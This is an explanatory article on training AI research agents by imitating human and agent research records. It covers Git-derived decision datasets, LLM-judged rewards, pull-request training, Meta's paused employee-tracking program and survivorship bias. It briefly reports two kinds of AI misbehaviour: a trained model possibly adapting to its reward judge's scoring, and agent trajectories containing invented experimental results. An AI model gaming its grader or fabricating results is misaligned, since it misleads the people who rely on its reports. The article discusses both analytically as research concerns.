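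Gong and colleagues also tried a different set of lessons, research patterns that GPT-6 Astra extracted from the trajectories. One pattern is to build a small problem that separates the possible causes when several could explain the same observation. The team simulated researchers asking GPT-5.6 Sol for advice. In the two conversations they present, the patterns led the model to suggest finding out which component needed repair instead of trying a remedy. The researcher in the leaf project did the same by looking at the photographs rather than increasing the dropout. Two selected conversations are weak evidence, but they illustrate the kind of judgment that developers hope to get from research records.

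### Training a small model on the trajectories

In the second experiment, Gong and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, an openly available model with about 8 billion parameters. From each of 125 trajectories, they took the first three decisions the model had to predict, which gave 375 training examples. The first stage was behavior cloning with the same loss as in the leaf example, but the history contained only a fixed instruction and the earlier decisions, without observations.

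The team tracked perplexity and the next-decision match on projects outside the training data. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token, so a perplexity of 5 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing between five equally likely tokens. Perplexity kept falling throughout the five epochs of training (an epoch is one pass through the data), but the next-decision match rose from 1.03 to 1.20 by the third epoch and then stopped improving.

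The two measures can diverge because they respond to different changes in the model. Suppose the model's probability for the recorded decision rises from 5% to 10%, while a different decision stays at 30%. The perplexity falls, but the model still proposes the wrong decision, and the judge evaluates only the proposal. Perplexity also falls as the model learns the dataset's typical wording and details that don't count toward a match. Lower perplexity on new projects therefore isn't enough to show a developer that the imitator is making better choices.

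The second stage therefore used reinforcement learning to train on the match itself. For each history, the model wrote eight predictions and GPT-5.6 Sol scored them. Training then made the predictions that scored above the group's average more likely and those below it less likely. If the eight scores were 4, 2, 2, 1, 1, 1, 1 and 0, the average would be 1.5, so the best prediction would be 2.5 points above average and the worst 1.5 below. If all eight scores were equal, training would drop the group, because there would be no reason to prefer one prediction to another.

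This is reinforcement learning, but the model is rewarded for proposing what the researchers did, regardless of the outcome, so it is still learning by imitation. Unlike in behavior cloning, it doesn't have to reproduce the researchers' decision word for word.

| Stage of training | Match, GPT-5.6 Sol | Match, Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Original Qwen3-8B | 1.03 | 1.22 |
| After 3 epochs of behavior cloning | 1.20 | 1.33 |
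| After 7 epochs of reinforcement learning | 1.51 | 1.67 |
| After 10 epochs of reinforcement learning | 1.51 | 1.64 |

Reinforcement learning raised the match from 1.20 to 1.51, a larger gain than behavior cloning had achieved. GPT-5.6 Sol supplied both the reward and the test score, so the model could have learned to produce whatever that particular judge scores highly. Opus 5 was not used in the reward, and the scores it gave rose by about the same amount, which suggests that most of the gain is not specific to GPT-5.6 Sol. Between the seventh and tenth epochs, however, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 1.505 to 1.510 while Opus 5's fell from 1.674 to 1.637. These changes are small enough to be noise, but they are also consistent with the model beginning to adapt to GPT-5.6 Sol's scoring.

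Using Opus 5 as a second judge can't rule out every problem of this kind, because both judges follow the same scoring rules. A model that learned which components and operations are most common in young projects would score better with both without understanding any particular project. GPT-5.6 Sol also wrote the descriptions of the decisions that served as the right answers, rewarded the imitator for matching them and graded the result.

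The trained model's score of 1.51 is also still well below the 2.39 that the same judge gave on average to artificial predictions deliberately about something else in the same area. This is hardly surprising with only 375 training examples and a small model, and a larger dataset might do much better. The experiments show that decisions from Git histories contain patterns that apply to new projects. They don't show that learning these patterns leads to better research, because no model had to carry out the decisions it proposed.

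### Training on software histories

Software developers have left far more usable records than researchers, and models trained on them can be evaluated with a test that ResearchTrails lacks. The usual unit is the pull request, a proposed change to a shared codebase that other developers discuss and then merge or reject. It often links to an issue, usually a bug report. The issue describes the situation and the reason for the change, and the merged code is the action.

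Wei, Duchenne and colleagues at Meta (2025) trained a model on such records in *SWE-RL*. They collected GitHub activity from January 2015 to August 2024, filtered it to about 11 million pull requests, and selected ones that fixed a reported bug. The model, a version of Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters, received the bug report and the relevant files and wrote its own fix. A fix in the wrong format earned a reward of −1. Any other fix earned a reward from 0 to 1, based on how similar its text was to the developers' fix.

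Wei and colleagues also tried a reward that required an exact match, but the model's average reward stayed near zero because there are many ways to write a fix. Partial credit gave the model something to learn from. However, they acknowledge that a fix that works equally well but looks different earns less, so the model may stop exploring alternatives.

Like the match score for research decisions, this reward measures resemblance to what people did. The trained model was evaluated, however, on whether its code worked when run, using the 500 real software problems in SWE-bench Verified. It solved 41.0% of them, which Wei and colleagues reported as the best result at the time for a model with fewer than 100 billion parameters. To reach this score, it wrote 500 candidate fixes for each problem and used its own tests to choose one.

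In a simpler comparison, each model got the files that needed changing and a single attempt. The original Llama scored 5.4, a version with supervised fine-tuning scored 29.6, and the version with reinforcement learning scored 34.8. Much of the initial jump came from learning to write edits in the required format. The original model did this only 12.2% of the time and both trained versions did it about 96% of the time, so format can't explain the 5.2-point gap between the trained versions. The fine-tuning data included reasoning that a Llama model had written, as well as general coding and conversation examples, so this isn't a clean comparison of behavior cloning with reinforcement learning.

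Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Pull Requests as a Training Signal for Repo-Level Code Editing*, trained a model to predict developers' changes directly. They began with 16.4 million pull requests and kept only 18.6% after cleaning. Many of those removed changed no important source code, came from automated accounts or had never been merged. They then rebuilt each remaining change as a set of edits and kept it only if applying the edits to the old code reproduced the new code exactly. The final training set contained about 2 million pull requests, roughly 150 times the number of decisions in ResearchTrails.

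After this training and a second stage on bug-fixing tasks, the 32-billion-parameter model scored 12.3 percentage points higher on SWE-bench Verified than the standard instruction-trained version. The gain reflects both stages, so the pull requests may account for only part of it. Still, the two software studies show that a model can learn from records of people's work and then do better on a test of whether its code works.

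How far these results apply to research is less clear. A bug report describes the problem, and tests determine whether the model has fixed it. A trajectory in ResearchTrails often includes the choice of what to investigate, but not the observations that prompted that choice or a test of whether it was wise. The software results are therefore better evidence for the parts of research that resemble programming, such as implementing a method, than for choosing the next experiment.

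Finished code can also help an agent with those parts, even without its commit history. *Repo-To-Skill* (2026) describes a research agent that condenses repositories into skills for making methods work in practice. Its library contains more than 5,000 skills from 1,000 widely used machine learning repositories. With the same model, GPT-5.5, and the same budget for the tasks, the agent with skills scored 134.3% higher on MLE-bench, a set of machine learning competitions, and 34.4% higher on PaperBench, where agents replicate published research. The agent can also write skills for a particular task, so the library may not account for all of the gains.

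These improvements in actual results are large, whereas a skill from finished papers hardly helped Gemini. This may be because repositories contain practical details that papers leave out, and because knowing how to make a method work differs from knowing what researchers tend to try next. Gong and colleagues did not test whether their skill improves an agent's results on benchmarks like these, which would be a more demanding test than predicting the next decision.

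## How scarce is recorded research, and what can fill the gap?

ResearchTrails is probably the largest public collection of human research trajectories, yet its 13,271 decisions would fill only about four novels. This assumes that each decision takes 40 tokens, or about 30 words, to describe, for a total of about 530,000 tokens. Developers of recent language models use more than 10 trillion tokens for pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from general text before any fine-tuning. Ten trillion tokens is about 19 million times the total for the decisions.

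This count includes only the finished descriptions. GPT-5.6 Sol read about 1.2 billion tokens to extract them, but that figure overstates the size of the research record because each call repeated the instructions and the decisions found so far, and most commits were irrelevant.

Processing more papers would add only a limited amount of data. *Grow a Research World for AI-Scientists* (Lu, Konan and Liu, 2026) counted 124,816 AI papers that appeared online between January 2025 and the start of March 2026. If 3.9% of them had a usable code history, the same share as in ResearchTrails, they would yield about 4,900 trajectories and 109,000 decisions.

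| What is counted | Arithmetic | Tokens | Compared with 10 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions in ResearchTrails | 13,271 × 40 | 0.53 million | 1 in 19 million |
| Decisions from 14 months of AI papers | 109,000 × 40 | 4.4 million | 1 in 2.3 million |
| Everything GPT-5.6 Sol read | 8,543 × 143,042 | 1.2 billion | 1 in 8,200 |

These ratios overstate the shortage. Pretraining already covers what dropout is and when people use it, so fine-tuning mainly has to train the model to choose the next step. WebGPT needed only about 6,000 recorded sessions, and Gong and colleagues saw some improvement from 375 examples. The more serious problem is that the examples have to cover the kinds of situations the imitator will face, and research situations vary enormously.

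### Why chess and robotics have it easier

Thousands of chess players reach the same opening positions, so a model can learn which moves different people chose there and how the games ended. The rules never change, and a computer can produce millions of new games by playing against itself. Robot demonstrations take more work to collect, but a person can show a robot how to fold a towel, then unfold it and start again, fifty times in an afternoon.

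A research project lasts much longer than a chess game and contains fewer decisions. The median project in ResearchTrails has 15 decisions. If a project like this takes four months, one researcher needs about 22 years to make 1,000 decisions. A chess player who plays ten games a week, with 40 moves in each, makes 1,000 moves in two and a half weeks.

Each research decision also happens only once. In the leaf project, one researcher inspected the misclassified photographs after dropout failed. If a hundred researchers had seen the same results and 70 had done this, an imitator could learn that it was the usual choice. A single record can't show whether the choice was typical or peculiar to this researcher. Nobody is likely to pay another 99 people to repeat the project, since its question already has an answer. The imitator therefore has to generalize from other projects that reached a similar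 point, and it may not have seen many.

Differences between fields make this harder. Testing after every change makes sense when a test takes ten minutes, but not when it requires a six-month study in mice. ResearchTrails comes entirely from one machine learning conference. Gong and colleagues suggest extending it to fields such as biology and physics, but code histories would capture only the programming part of that work.

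### Paying researchers to record their work

The most direct remedy is to hire researchers and record them. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, did something close to this for RE-Bench (2024), a benchmark of seven machine learning research tasks. It collected 71 attempts by 61 human experts, each lasting eight hours. METR wanted a human standard against which to compare AI agents, not training data, but the same arrangement could produce trajectories. (In the original comparison, the best agents scored about four times as high as the experts when both had two hours, while the experts were slightly ahead at eight. Those agents are now long out of date.)

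A thousand such days might cost roughly $1.3 million. This assumes that an expert earns $150 an hour and uses four graphics processors (GPUs) that rent for $3 an hour each, so an eight-hour day costs $1,200 in pay and $96 in computing. Finding the experts and designing the tasks would add to this. Cai, Saeidi and Behl (2026) call manual data collection "prohibitively expensive" in *ML-AutoResearch* but give no figure. That may be true for a university group, but a large AI company could easily afford a thousand days.

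Recording complete projects is much more expensive. At the same rates, a three-month project with 60 working days costs about $78,000 to record, and a thousand such projects cost about $78 million.

| Commissioned work | Total cost | Decisions | Cost per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 one-day tasks | $1.3 million | 5,000 | $260 |
| 1,000 three-month projects | $78 million | 15,000 | $5,200 |

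The table assumes five decisions in a one-day task, as in the leaf project, and 15 in a three-month project, the median in ResearchTrails. One-day tasks are cheaper per decision partly because the organizer has already done some of the research. The expert receives a question known to be feasible within a day and a way to measure progress. A recording of a one-day task can show how the expert debugs a training run or reacts to a surprising result, but not how they choose a question or decide after six weeks that it was the wrong one. A developer with a fixed budget therefore has to choose between many examples of short-term decisions and a few examples of long-term ones.

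### Recording employees at work

Recording people who are already doing their jobs avoids most of this cost. Meta attempted this on a large scale in April 2026, when it announced the Model Capability Initiative. According to Entrepreneur's *‘This Makes Me Super Uncomfortable’*, which cites Reuters, Meta began installing software on the work computers of its US employees and contractors. The software logged mouse movements, click locations and keystrokes, and took periodic screenshots. It ran on approved applications and websites, including Gmail, Google Chat and the code editor VS Code.

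If Meta had recorded 10,000 people for one eight-hour day, it would have collected 80,000 hours of work, ten times as much as in the thousand commissioned days. But very little of this would have been research, and Meta had a different purpose. Business Standard's *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (2026) quotes an internal announcement in which the company wrote that AI models already "excel at research and technical skills like coding" but lack some basic computer skills, such as choosing from dropdown menus.

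The recordings may still include some AI research, since Business Standard reports that Meta launched the program within its AI unit before announcing it to employees. To train a research agent on these recordings, a developer would have to find the research in them, then group thousands of clicks and keystrokes into decisions. The reasons for those decisions would mostly be missing, as in any screen recording.

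Employees soon objected to the program. When one asked how to opt out, Meta's chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, replied that this was not possible on a work laptop. Employees worried that the software would capture passwords, immigration documents and credit card details. Some also feared they were training their replacements. TechTarget's *Meta's AI training with keystrokes* notes that the announcement came after Meta had laid off about 10% of its workforce.

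Toohey (2026) reports in *Meta backs off tracking workers' keystrokes after they revolt* that more than 1,500 employees had signed a petition against the program by June 3. Business Standard later put the number at more than 1,800. Shortly before June 3, Meta had told staff in a memo seen by the BBC that they could pause the recording for up to 30 minutes at a time or ask for an exemption. Hale (2026), in *'We have heard your concerns'*, doubted that Meta would grant every request for a permanent exemption. Opposing employees said the pauses did not go far enough and demanded that Meta scrap the program.

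Then a Meta engineer discovered that people throughout the company could access the recordings, which included private conversations. *Meta is 'pausing' employee tracking program* (Washenko, 2026) reported on June 22 that Meta had paused the program, and it was still suspended in mid-September. Meta has indicated that participation would be optional if the program returned, but it hasn't explained how it used the recordings or whether it trained any model on them.

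Making participation optional would address the employees' main complaint, but it would reduce the amount of data and might change whose work it covers. Researchers with sensitive projects, for example, would have more reason to decline. ScholaWrite relied on volunteers and had ten participants. Meta's experience suggests that an employer has the technical means to end the shortage of raw recordings quickly, but may lose its employees' cooperation.

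### Copying AI agents instead

Developers can record an AI agent without the objections a human researcher might raise, and can have it repeat a task as often as they want. The agent's log also contains most of what human records leave out, because the agent receives its situation as text, writes down its reasoning, and gets the result of every command. Such a log, when used as training data, is called an agent-generated trajectory, and the agent that produced it is called the teacher. Unlike a model asked to reconstruct the research behind a finished paper, the teacher runs the experiments.

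Cai and colleagues used GPT-5 as the teacher and also had it invent the tasks. It proposed 1,000 machine learning topics, and for each one it described a task and named a suitable dataset. The pipeline looked up the dataset on Hugging Face, a website that hosts datasets and models. GPT-5 also wrote the starting code and the program that scores a solution. The pipeline checked each task by having GPT-5 attempt it. If the attempt produced an error, GPT-5 repaired the code or rewrote it from scratch. In the end, 555 tasks ran without errors and returned a valid score.

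The team then ran GPT-5 up to 256 times on each task and collected about 34,000 trajectories. It kept about 17,000, favoring those in which GPT-5 had improved on the starting code and discarding any longer than 32,768 tokens. The final set could therefore contain up to 557 million tokens, about a thousand times the estimated token count of the decisions in ResearchTrails.

Cai and colleagues used behavior cloning to train three student models, versions of Qwen3 with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters. The models' average scores on MLGym, a benchmark in which agents improve existing machine learning code, rose by 5.7%, 9.1% and 5.9% respectively. *AI Scientist via Synthetic Task Scaling*, an earlier version of the work by Cai and Behl, reported gains of 9% for the 4-billion-parameter model and 12% for the 8-billion-parameter one.

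The newer figures average three evaluation runs per model, and the runs varied considerably. The 8-billion-parameter model's mean score rose from 0.89 to 0.97, but the trained model's scores had a standard deviation of 0.07, nearly as large as the gain. The evidence that training helps is stronger than the evidence for how much it helps, because all three models also improved on a second benchmark, MLAgentBench, where the 14-billion-parameter model's score rose from 0.13 to 0.42.

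Among other things, the students learned to try another approach more often, where the original models had often repeated ineffective edits until they ran out of attempts. An imitator can probably learn this as well from an agent as from a person, but it is less clear what else it can learn from an agent. Cai and colleagues acknowledge that their method teaches an agent to carry out experiments and refine its work using feedback, but doesn't directly train exploration or scientific novelty.

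The choice of teacher also limits the data. GPT-5 never improved on the starting code in 195 of the 555 tasks, so those tasks contribute nothing if the developer keeps only successful trajectories. The students get the most practice on problems GPT-5 can already solve. GPT-5 also generated the topics, tasks and demonstrated solutions, so its biases about what counts as research affect every part of the data.

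Cai and colleagues tested whether a weaker teacher would be good enough by replacing GPT-5 with the openly available Qwen3-32B for the demonstrations only. The student models' average scores rose by about 3%, much less than the differences between runs, and the 8-billion-parameter model did worse after training in one of the three runs.

### Using published research as the task

Lu and colleagues avoid the problem of invented questions by starting from published papers. In their project, Scientist World, AI agents turn a paper into a task in which another agent tries to improve on the paper's method. The agents that build the task reproduce the method, often at a smaller scale to save computing time, and write rules to prevent shortcuts such as using a larger model. The agent that attempts the task scores 0 if it matches the paper's method and above 0 if it does better. A score of 100 is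 the average size of the scores in a reference group of leading models.

The first release contains 1,000 tasks. Building them took 2,286 GPU-hours, or about $7,000 at the price assumed earlier. The agents that built them also read 51 billion tokens, which probably cost far more. No person reviewed any of the papers or tasks.

Lu and colleagues also released about 6,400 hours of recordings of agents attempting the tasks. An average attempt lasts 5.4 hours and includes 25 experiments and about four revisions of the research idea. The collection includes attempts that did worse than the paper's method, and every attempt has a measured result. ResearchTrails, by contrast, has neither the results of experiments nor a score for the finished project.

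To test the data, Lu and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on 1,000 examples, each with a task description followed by an agent's reasoning and final idea. They first had to remove invented experimental results from the reasoning, which shows that agent-generated trajectories can contain false statements even when a computer has logged everything the agent did. The trained model proposed one idea for each of ten new papers. GPT-5.6 Sol implemented the ideas because a model as small as Qwen3-8B can't reliably carry out a whole project.

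The median score was 41 for ideas from the original model and 84 after behavior cloning. Further training that rewarded ideas based on their measured results raised it to 106. These scores are more informative than a next-decision match because another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, implemented and tested the ideas. But each median comes from only ten ideas, and the scores depend heavily on how GPT-5.6 Sol implemented them.

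In the benchmark that Lu and colleagues ran on ten of the tasks, agents beat the paper's method in 84% of attempts when they could start from it, and in 74% when they had to design their own. Developers may still have reason to want human trajectories, because the comparison favors the agents. The agents knew exactly which numbers to improve, and they worked on a reduced version of an experiment that the researchers had designed at full scale.

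The tasks also leave out much of what researchers have to decide. Lu and colleagues selected papers that improved a measurable quantity and excluded those that mainly contributed theory, a dataset or a single finding. In every task, someone had already found a question worth asking and a method that worked, so an agent never has to discover that the question was a mistake, though it can still fail to improve on the method.

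Scientist World may therefore be a better source than human records for learning how to raise a known score. But its trajectories contain only the teacher agent's judgment about which direction to choose when no score exists, and that judgment may be no better than the imitator's. Even the best model that Pan and colleagues tested often failed to identify the better of two directions. Discarding the teacher's unsuccessful attempts doesn't add the moves that an experienced researcher would have made but the teacher never considered.

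### Privacy, ownership and confidentiality

Human records therefore remain valuable, but the law and the interests of other people restrict who can collect them. According to Fox News' *Meta tracks workers to train AI agents*, US companies generally have broad authority to monitor employees if they give notice. TechTarget adds that some states, including California, Connecticut and Delaware, require written notice. In Europe, data protection law seldom treats an employee's consent as freely given, and TechTarget concludes that the EU would not allow a program like Meta's. An AI company with researchers in both the US and Europe might be able to record only some of them.

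Legal permission also isn't the same as informed consent. Biometric Update's *Meta tracks employee keystroke data for agentic AI model training* points out that Meta's employees agree to the monitoring of their work devices when they join. Someone who accepts monitoring for security reasons may still object to training a model that could do their job. Meta promised to use the data only for training and to keep it from managers, but the internal leak showed that keeping such promises depends on the company's ability to control access.

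Even a willing researcher can't always give permission alone. The employer may own the lab notebook, and collaborators, sponsors or patients may have rights over what it contains. A screen recording also captures messages from colleagues who never agreed to take part. Public code avoids some of these problems, but not all public code is free to use. Gong and colleagues excluded repositories whose licenses restricted research use.

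Confidentiality is a particular obstacle to sharing records of unfinished work. A model can reproduce parts of its training data, so a laboratory that shares its records risks revealing ideas to competitors before publishing or patenting them. Waiting until publication reduces this risk for the results in the paper, but not for ideas the team dropped and may want to return to. A laboratory that removes sensitive material before sharing its records is therefore likely to remove some of these dropped ideas, which are already missing from its papers.

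## What does the imitator learn when failures go unrecorded?

Confidentiality explains only some of the missing failures. Most are missing because researchers have little reason to carefully describe an experiment that led nowhere or to keep its files. This creates survivorship bias, since successful or tidy work is recorded more often than the rest. An imitator can copy only recorded work, so it learns a distorted version of what researchers do.

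### Where failures drop out

Selection takes place at five stages, from the choice of a project to the construction of the dataset.

| Stage | Who decides | What tends to go missing |
|---|---|---|
| Starting the work | Researchers and funders | Ideas that look unpromising or that nobody in the field tries |
| Logging the steps | The researcher | Quick tests and attempts that failed at once |
| Keeping the logs | The researcher or laboratory | Failed runs and the notebooks of people who left |
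| Publishing | Authors and journals | Projects without a positive result |
| Building the dataset | The developer | Short, messy or unsuccessful trajectories |

Papers can leave out most of the experiments behind them. In an article from Haverford College, the chemist Alexander Norquist said that a paper of his on five compounds would describe five reactions, although the work could have involved a hundred. A reader of the paper sees five successes in five attempts. The other reactions may be in a notebook, but notebooks have gaps too. In *Rolling the dice again*, Schrier and Norquist admit that chemists don't observe everything they should or write down everything they observe.

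ResearchTrails shows the effect of the last two stages. Teams later abandoned about 12% of the decisions in it, but every decision comes from a project that ended in a NeurIPS paper. Gong and colleagues also dropped 55 repositories in which their pipeline found fewer than five decisions, a cutoff that would exclude a project whose team settled its question quickly.

Developers who record AI agents capture the failed runs too and can choose whether to keep them. *Failure as a Process* (2026), a study of coding agents on command-line tasks, analyzed 1,794 complete runs, of which 1,184 failed. A developer who trained only on the successes would discard 66% of this collection. These counts exclude another 1,197 runs that crashed or never finished.

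### What selection does to a copied policy

Write π(a | h) for the probability that researchers take action a after history h, and k(a, h) for the chance that this action, once taken, ends up in the training data. With enough data, behavior cloning learns a policy proportional to the product of the two:

π̂(a | h) ∝ π(a | h) · k(a, h)

The first stage in the table affects π, because choosing what to try is part of the behavior. The other four determine k. A trajectory has to get through all four, so slight biases multiply. If each stage lets through 90% of successes and 60% of failures, about 66% of successes and 13% of failures reach the dataset. A success is then about five times as likely to be included as a failure.

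Suppose researchers use a risky method in half their projects and a safe one in the other half. The risky method succeeds 10% of the time and the safe one 60%. Out of 200 projects, 10 risky ones and 60 safe ones succeed. If only the successes are recorded, the imitator sees 70 decisions, 10 of them risky. It learns to choose the risky method 14% of the time, although the researchers chose it 50% of the time.

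The bias shrinks quickly if the data include some of the failures. The imitator would choose the risky method 23% of the time if a tenth of the failures were included, and 41% of the time if half were.

If every success is worth the same, an imitator that learns only from successes does better than the researchers it imitates. The researchers succeeded in 35% of their projects, while an imitator that chooses the risky method 14% of the time would succeed in 53%. But scientists often take risks because a risky success would be worth much more than a safe one. The next table gives the average value of a project, counting a safe success as 1.

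| Value of a risky success | Researchers | Imitator trained on successes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.35 | 0.53 |
| 6 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 20 | 1.30 | 0.80 |

The two policies produce equal value when a risky success is worth six safe ones, because the safe method succeeds six times as often. Above that, the imitator does worse than the people it copied, even though it fails less often. If a risky success is worth 20 safe ones, the imitator loses more than a third of the value. A developer who measured only the success rate would think the training had worked well.

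Selection can also favor actions for reasons unrelated to success. ResearchTrails, for example, includes only decisions visible in commits. A researcher who rules out an idea with an hour of algebra leaves no commit, so an imitator trained on this dataset will tend to write code where the researcher would have worked the problem out by hand.

### The missing decision to stop

Some actions have almost no chance of reaching the dataset. Researchers who give up on a project usually publish no paper about it, and a developer who starts from papers will never find the repository. In the formula, k is zero for giving up, so the imitator's probability of giving up is also zero, however often researchers do it.

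Suppose 100 projects have made no progress for a month. Researchers stop 60 of them and continue the other 40, 10 of which eventually lead to a paper. If the dataset includes only projects that led to papers, it contains 10 stalled projects, and the researchers continued in all of them. An imitator would learn that researchers always persist, even though they stopped most of the projects and only a quarter of those they continued led to a paper.

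In the leaf project, the second camera's photographs might have been too blurred to show the disease. It would then have been sensible to abandon those photographs, or the entire project if there were no others. A model trained only on successful projects would probably suggest another way to vary the colors.

The data includes decisions to drop one idea and continue with another, so an imitator can learn to change direction within a project. But it can't learn from these decisions when to give up on the project's question, which matters because the time spent on a hopeless project could go to a better one.

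Agent-generated data often have the same gap. *Training the Orchestrator* (2026) describes a system for solving formal planning problems, such as finding a sequence of steps that reaches a goal. Its developers kept a teacher's run only if a program confirmed that the final plan was valid, and discarded any run that ran out of budget without producing one. This makes sense for puzzles known to have a solution, but a research question may not have one.

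### What failed chemistry experiments can add

Two chemistry studies tested what happens when missing experiments are added back to the data. In 2016, Paul Raccuglia, Norquist and colleagues at Haverford collected nearly 4,000 reactions from a decade of notebooks in Norquist's laboratory. Scientific American's *Lab Failures Turn to Gold in Search for New Materials* reports that many of these had failed and that nobody had digitized them. The reactions were attempts to grow crystals of templated vanadium selenites, solids that combine vanadium, selenium and oxygen with an organic component.

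The team described each reaction by nearly 300 properties, such as temperature, acidity and the quantities of the ingredients. They trained a support vector machine, an algorithm that looks for a boundary between two classes, in this case successful and failed reactions. They then tested it in the laboratory with 34 organic building blocks they had not tried before. According to ChemistryViews, the reactions the model recommended succeeded 89% of the time, compared with 78% for those chosen by experienced chemists. The model did as well with unfamiliar molecules as with ones that resembled its training data.

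The difference of 11 percentage points is between the model and chemists, not between the model and the same model trained without failures, so it doesn't measure how much the failures contributed. But the method could not have worked without them, because an algorithm trained only on successes can't find the boundary between success and failure. The failures also helped the chemists, because the team converted the model into a flowchart that suggested three new hypotheses about which properties matter for different groups of molecules.

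Old notebooks can supply the failures that researchers never published, but not the experiments that nobody tried. In *Anthropogenic biases in chemical reaction data hinder exploratory inorganic synthesis*, Jia, Lynch and colleagues (2019) studied which experiments chemists choose to run in a related group of materials. They found that chemists kept returning to the same ingredients. Of the 415 amines (a class of organic molecules) in published crystal structures, the most popular 17% appeared in 79% of the structures. Chemists also kept returning to the same conditions. In notebooks covering three years of work by three students, nearly all of the 557 reactions were at pH 8, the value used in an earlier publication.

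Jia and colleagues tested whether the popular amines were chosen because they worked better. They ran 548 reactions with randomly chosen acidity and quantities, about ten for each of 55 amines. The students who scored the crystals did not know which amines were popular. At least one reaction succeeded for 17 of the 27 popular amines (63%) and for 21 of the 28 others (75%). This difference could easily be due to chance, but it doesn't support the idea that the popular amines work better.

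Jia and colleagues then trained one set of models on reactions the students had chosen and another on the random reactions. They restricted both training sets to the same 37 amines and tested the best model from each on 110 new reactions with 11 other amines.

| Training data | Reactions | Accuracy | Share of successful reactions recognized |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen by students | 467 | 69% | 46% |
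| Chosen at random | 370 | 79% | 85% |

Only 41 of the 110 test reactions succeeded, so a model that always predicted failure would have scored 63%. The model trained on the students' reactions did little better. The comparison somewhat favors the model trained on random reactions, because the test reactions were also random. However, missing failures can't explain the gap, because the students' data included their failures. Their data did lack variety in the reaction conditions.

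In a further test, the human-trained model was accurate on familiar reactions but missed others that worked. The team ran 100 reactions that only one of the two models predicted would succeed. For two amines, each model predicted successes that the other did not, and the human-trained model was slightly more reliable, with 16 of its 20 predictions proving correct against 12 of 20 for the model trained on random reactions. For six other amines, only the model trained on random reactions made such predictions, and at least one of them was correct for each amine.

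The models in both studies predicted whether a proposed reaction would succeed, not what a researcher would do next, so neither study involved behavior cloning. An imitator trained on the students' notebooks would choose pH 8 nearly every time, whether or not the notebooks included failures. An imitator trained on the random reactions would choose at random and learn nothing about how chemists decide, even though such data can be excellent for predicting which reactions work.

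In research too, failures contain information about which actions are worth taking, but even a complete record of them leaves out the choices researchers never made. An imitator could propose experiments, and a separate model trained on both successes and failures could reject the ones likely to fail. That model's training data would need to include some experiments outside the researchers' usual habits, or it would reject too many unfamiliar ideas.

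Failures seem most useful when successes are rare. Toniato, Vaucher and colleagues (2025), in *Negative chemical data boosts language models in reaction outcome prediction*, started with a language model that had learned to predict reaction products from US patents. They then trained it further, either by supervised fine-tuning on successful reactions or by reinforcement learning with a reward based on both successes and failures. With 22 successful reactions, fine-tuning left accuracy unchanged at 54.9%, while reinforcement learning, which also used 748 failures, raised it to 58.6%. With 220 successful reactions, fine-tuning did better, reaching 68.5% against 63.2% for reinforcement learning.

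On a second dataset from real laboratory experiments, the failures helped in both cases, though the gain was only 1.4 percentage points when successes were plentiful. These models predict reactions rather than decisions, but the results suggest that a research agent might benefit most from failures in areas where people have few successes to copy.

### Training only on successes, on purpose

Many developers deliberately discard failures. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) describes this technique, filtered behavior cloning, as keeping only the demonstrations that earned a high reward and then cloning as usual. If the technique works, the absence of failures from research records might be an advantage.

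*Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (Russo, 2026) makes a theoretical case for imitating successful trajectories. It proves that doing so gives the largest improvement possible within a certain distance of the original policy, where the data determine that distance. In the two-method example, moving from 50% to 14% risky choices raises the success rate as much as any change of that size could. The proof defines improvement by whatever counts as success, so it doesn't protect against a definition that treats a breakthrough and a routine result as equal.

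Recent experiments support the technique too. In *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo*, Gao, Yu and colleagues (2026) taught an agent to improve a small language model's performance on a given task, a common job in AI research. They built 281 such tasks from published datasets and recorded leading models attempting them. An outcome filter removed attempts that didn't improve the small model, and a behavior filter removed attempts with bad habits, such as repeatedly changing the training settings without looking at the model's mistakes. They then trained Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an openly available model, on the 324 attempts that passed both filters.

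The next table shows how well the resulting agents did on 12 tasks outside the training set. A score of 0 means the agent failed to improve the small models, and 100 means it made them as good as the versions their developers had trained to follow instructions. AIME is a mathematics competition and the hardest of the four subjects tested.

| Training data | Overall score | AIME score |
|---|---|---|
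| None (original model) | 5.80 | not reported |
| Attempts that passed the outcome filter | 26.13 | 4.12 |
| Attempts that passed the behavior filter | 30.66 | 0.00 |
| Attempts that passed both filters | 53.29 | 0.00 |

Selecting for sound behavior worked better than selecting for success, and selecting for both worked far better than either alone. Bad work can succeed by luck and careful work can fail, so each filter removes examples the other keeps. Gao and colleagues did not report a model trained on all the attempts, so their experiment doesn't show how much filtering helps.

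The zero for AIME illustrates the problem with filtering by success, which removed most of the examples in the area where the agent needed the most help. The training tasks included many difficult mathematical ones, but the recorded attempts at them rarely produced an improvement, so the outcome filter removed them. Gao and colleagues give this as the reason the agent had little guidance for AIME.

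Gao and colleagues' filter also differs from ordinary survivorship. They judged whole sessions, so a successful session still contained its failed steps. In a sample of 100 sessions, the recorded models averaged 9.25 rounds of training and testing per session, of which only 3.32 improved on the best score so far. An imitator trained on these sessions sees many disappointing results and what the teacher did next, both of which a cleaned-up Git history or a finished paper leaves out.

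A developer can make the comparison between attempts fairer by giving an agent the same task each time. If an agent tries one task 50 times and succeeds in ten, the successful attempts probably contain better decisions than the failed ones. But when 50 researchers each work on a different question and only ten publish, those ten may just have had easier questions. An imitator trained on their work could learn to prefer easy questions without learning how to answer hard ones.

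*Terminal Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that work through typed commands, warns that deliberately keeping only successful runs can remove the steps an agent needs to learn diagnosis and recovery. Its examples of underrepresented failures include broken installations, conflicting software versions and decisions to undo a change. Research agents encounter the same problems when they run code.

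Repeating the process strengthens this selection. In the example with the two methods, suppose the developer collects the imitator's own successes and trains a new model on them. The share of risky choices falls from 14% to 2.7%, then to 0.5% after another round. The success rate keeps rising towards 60%, but the agent has practically stopped attempting anything ambitious.

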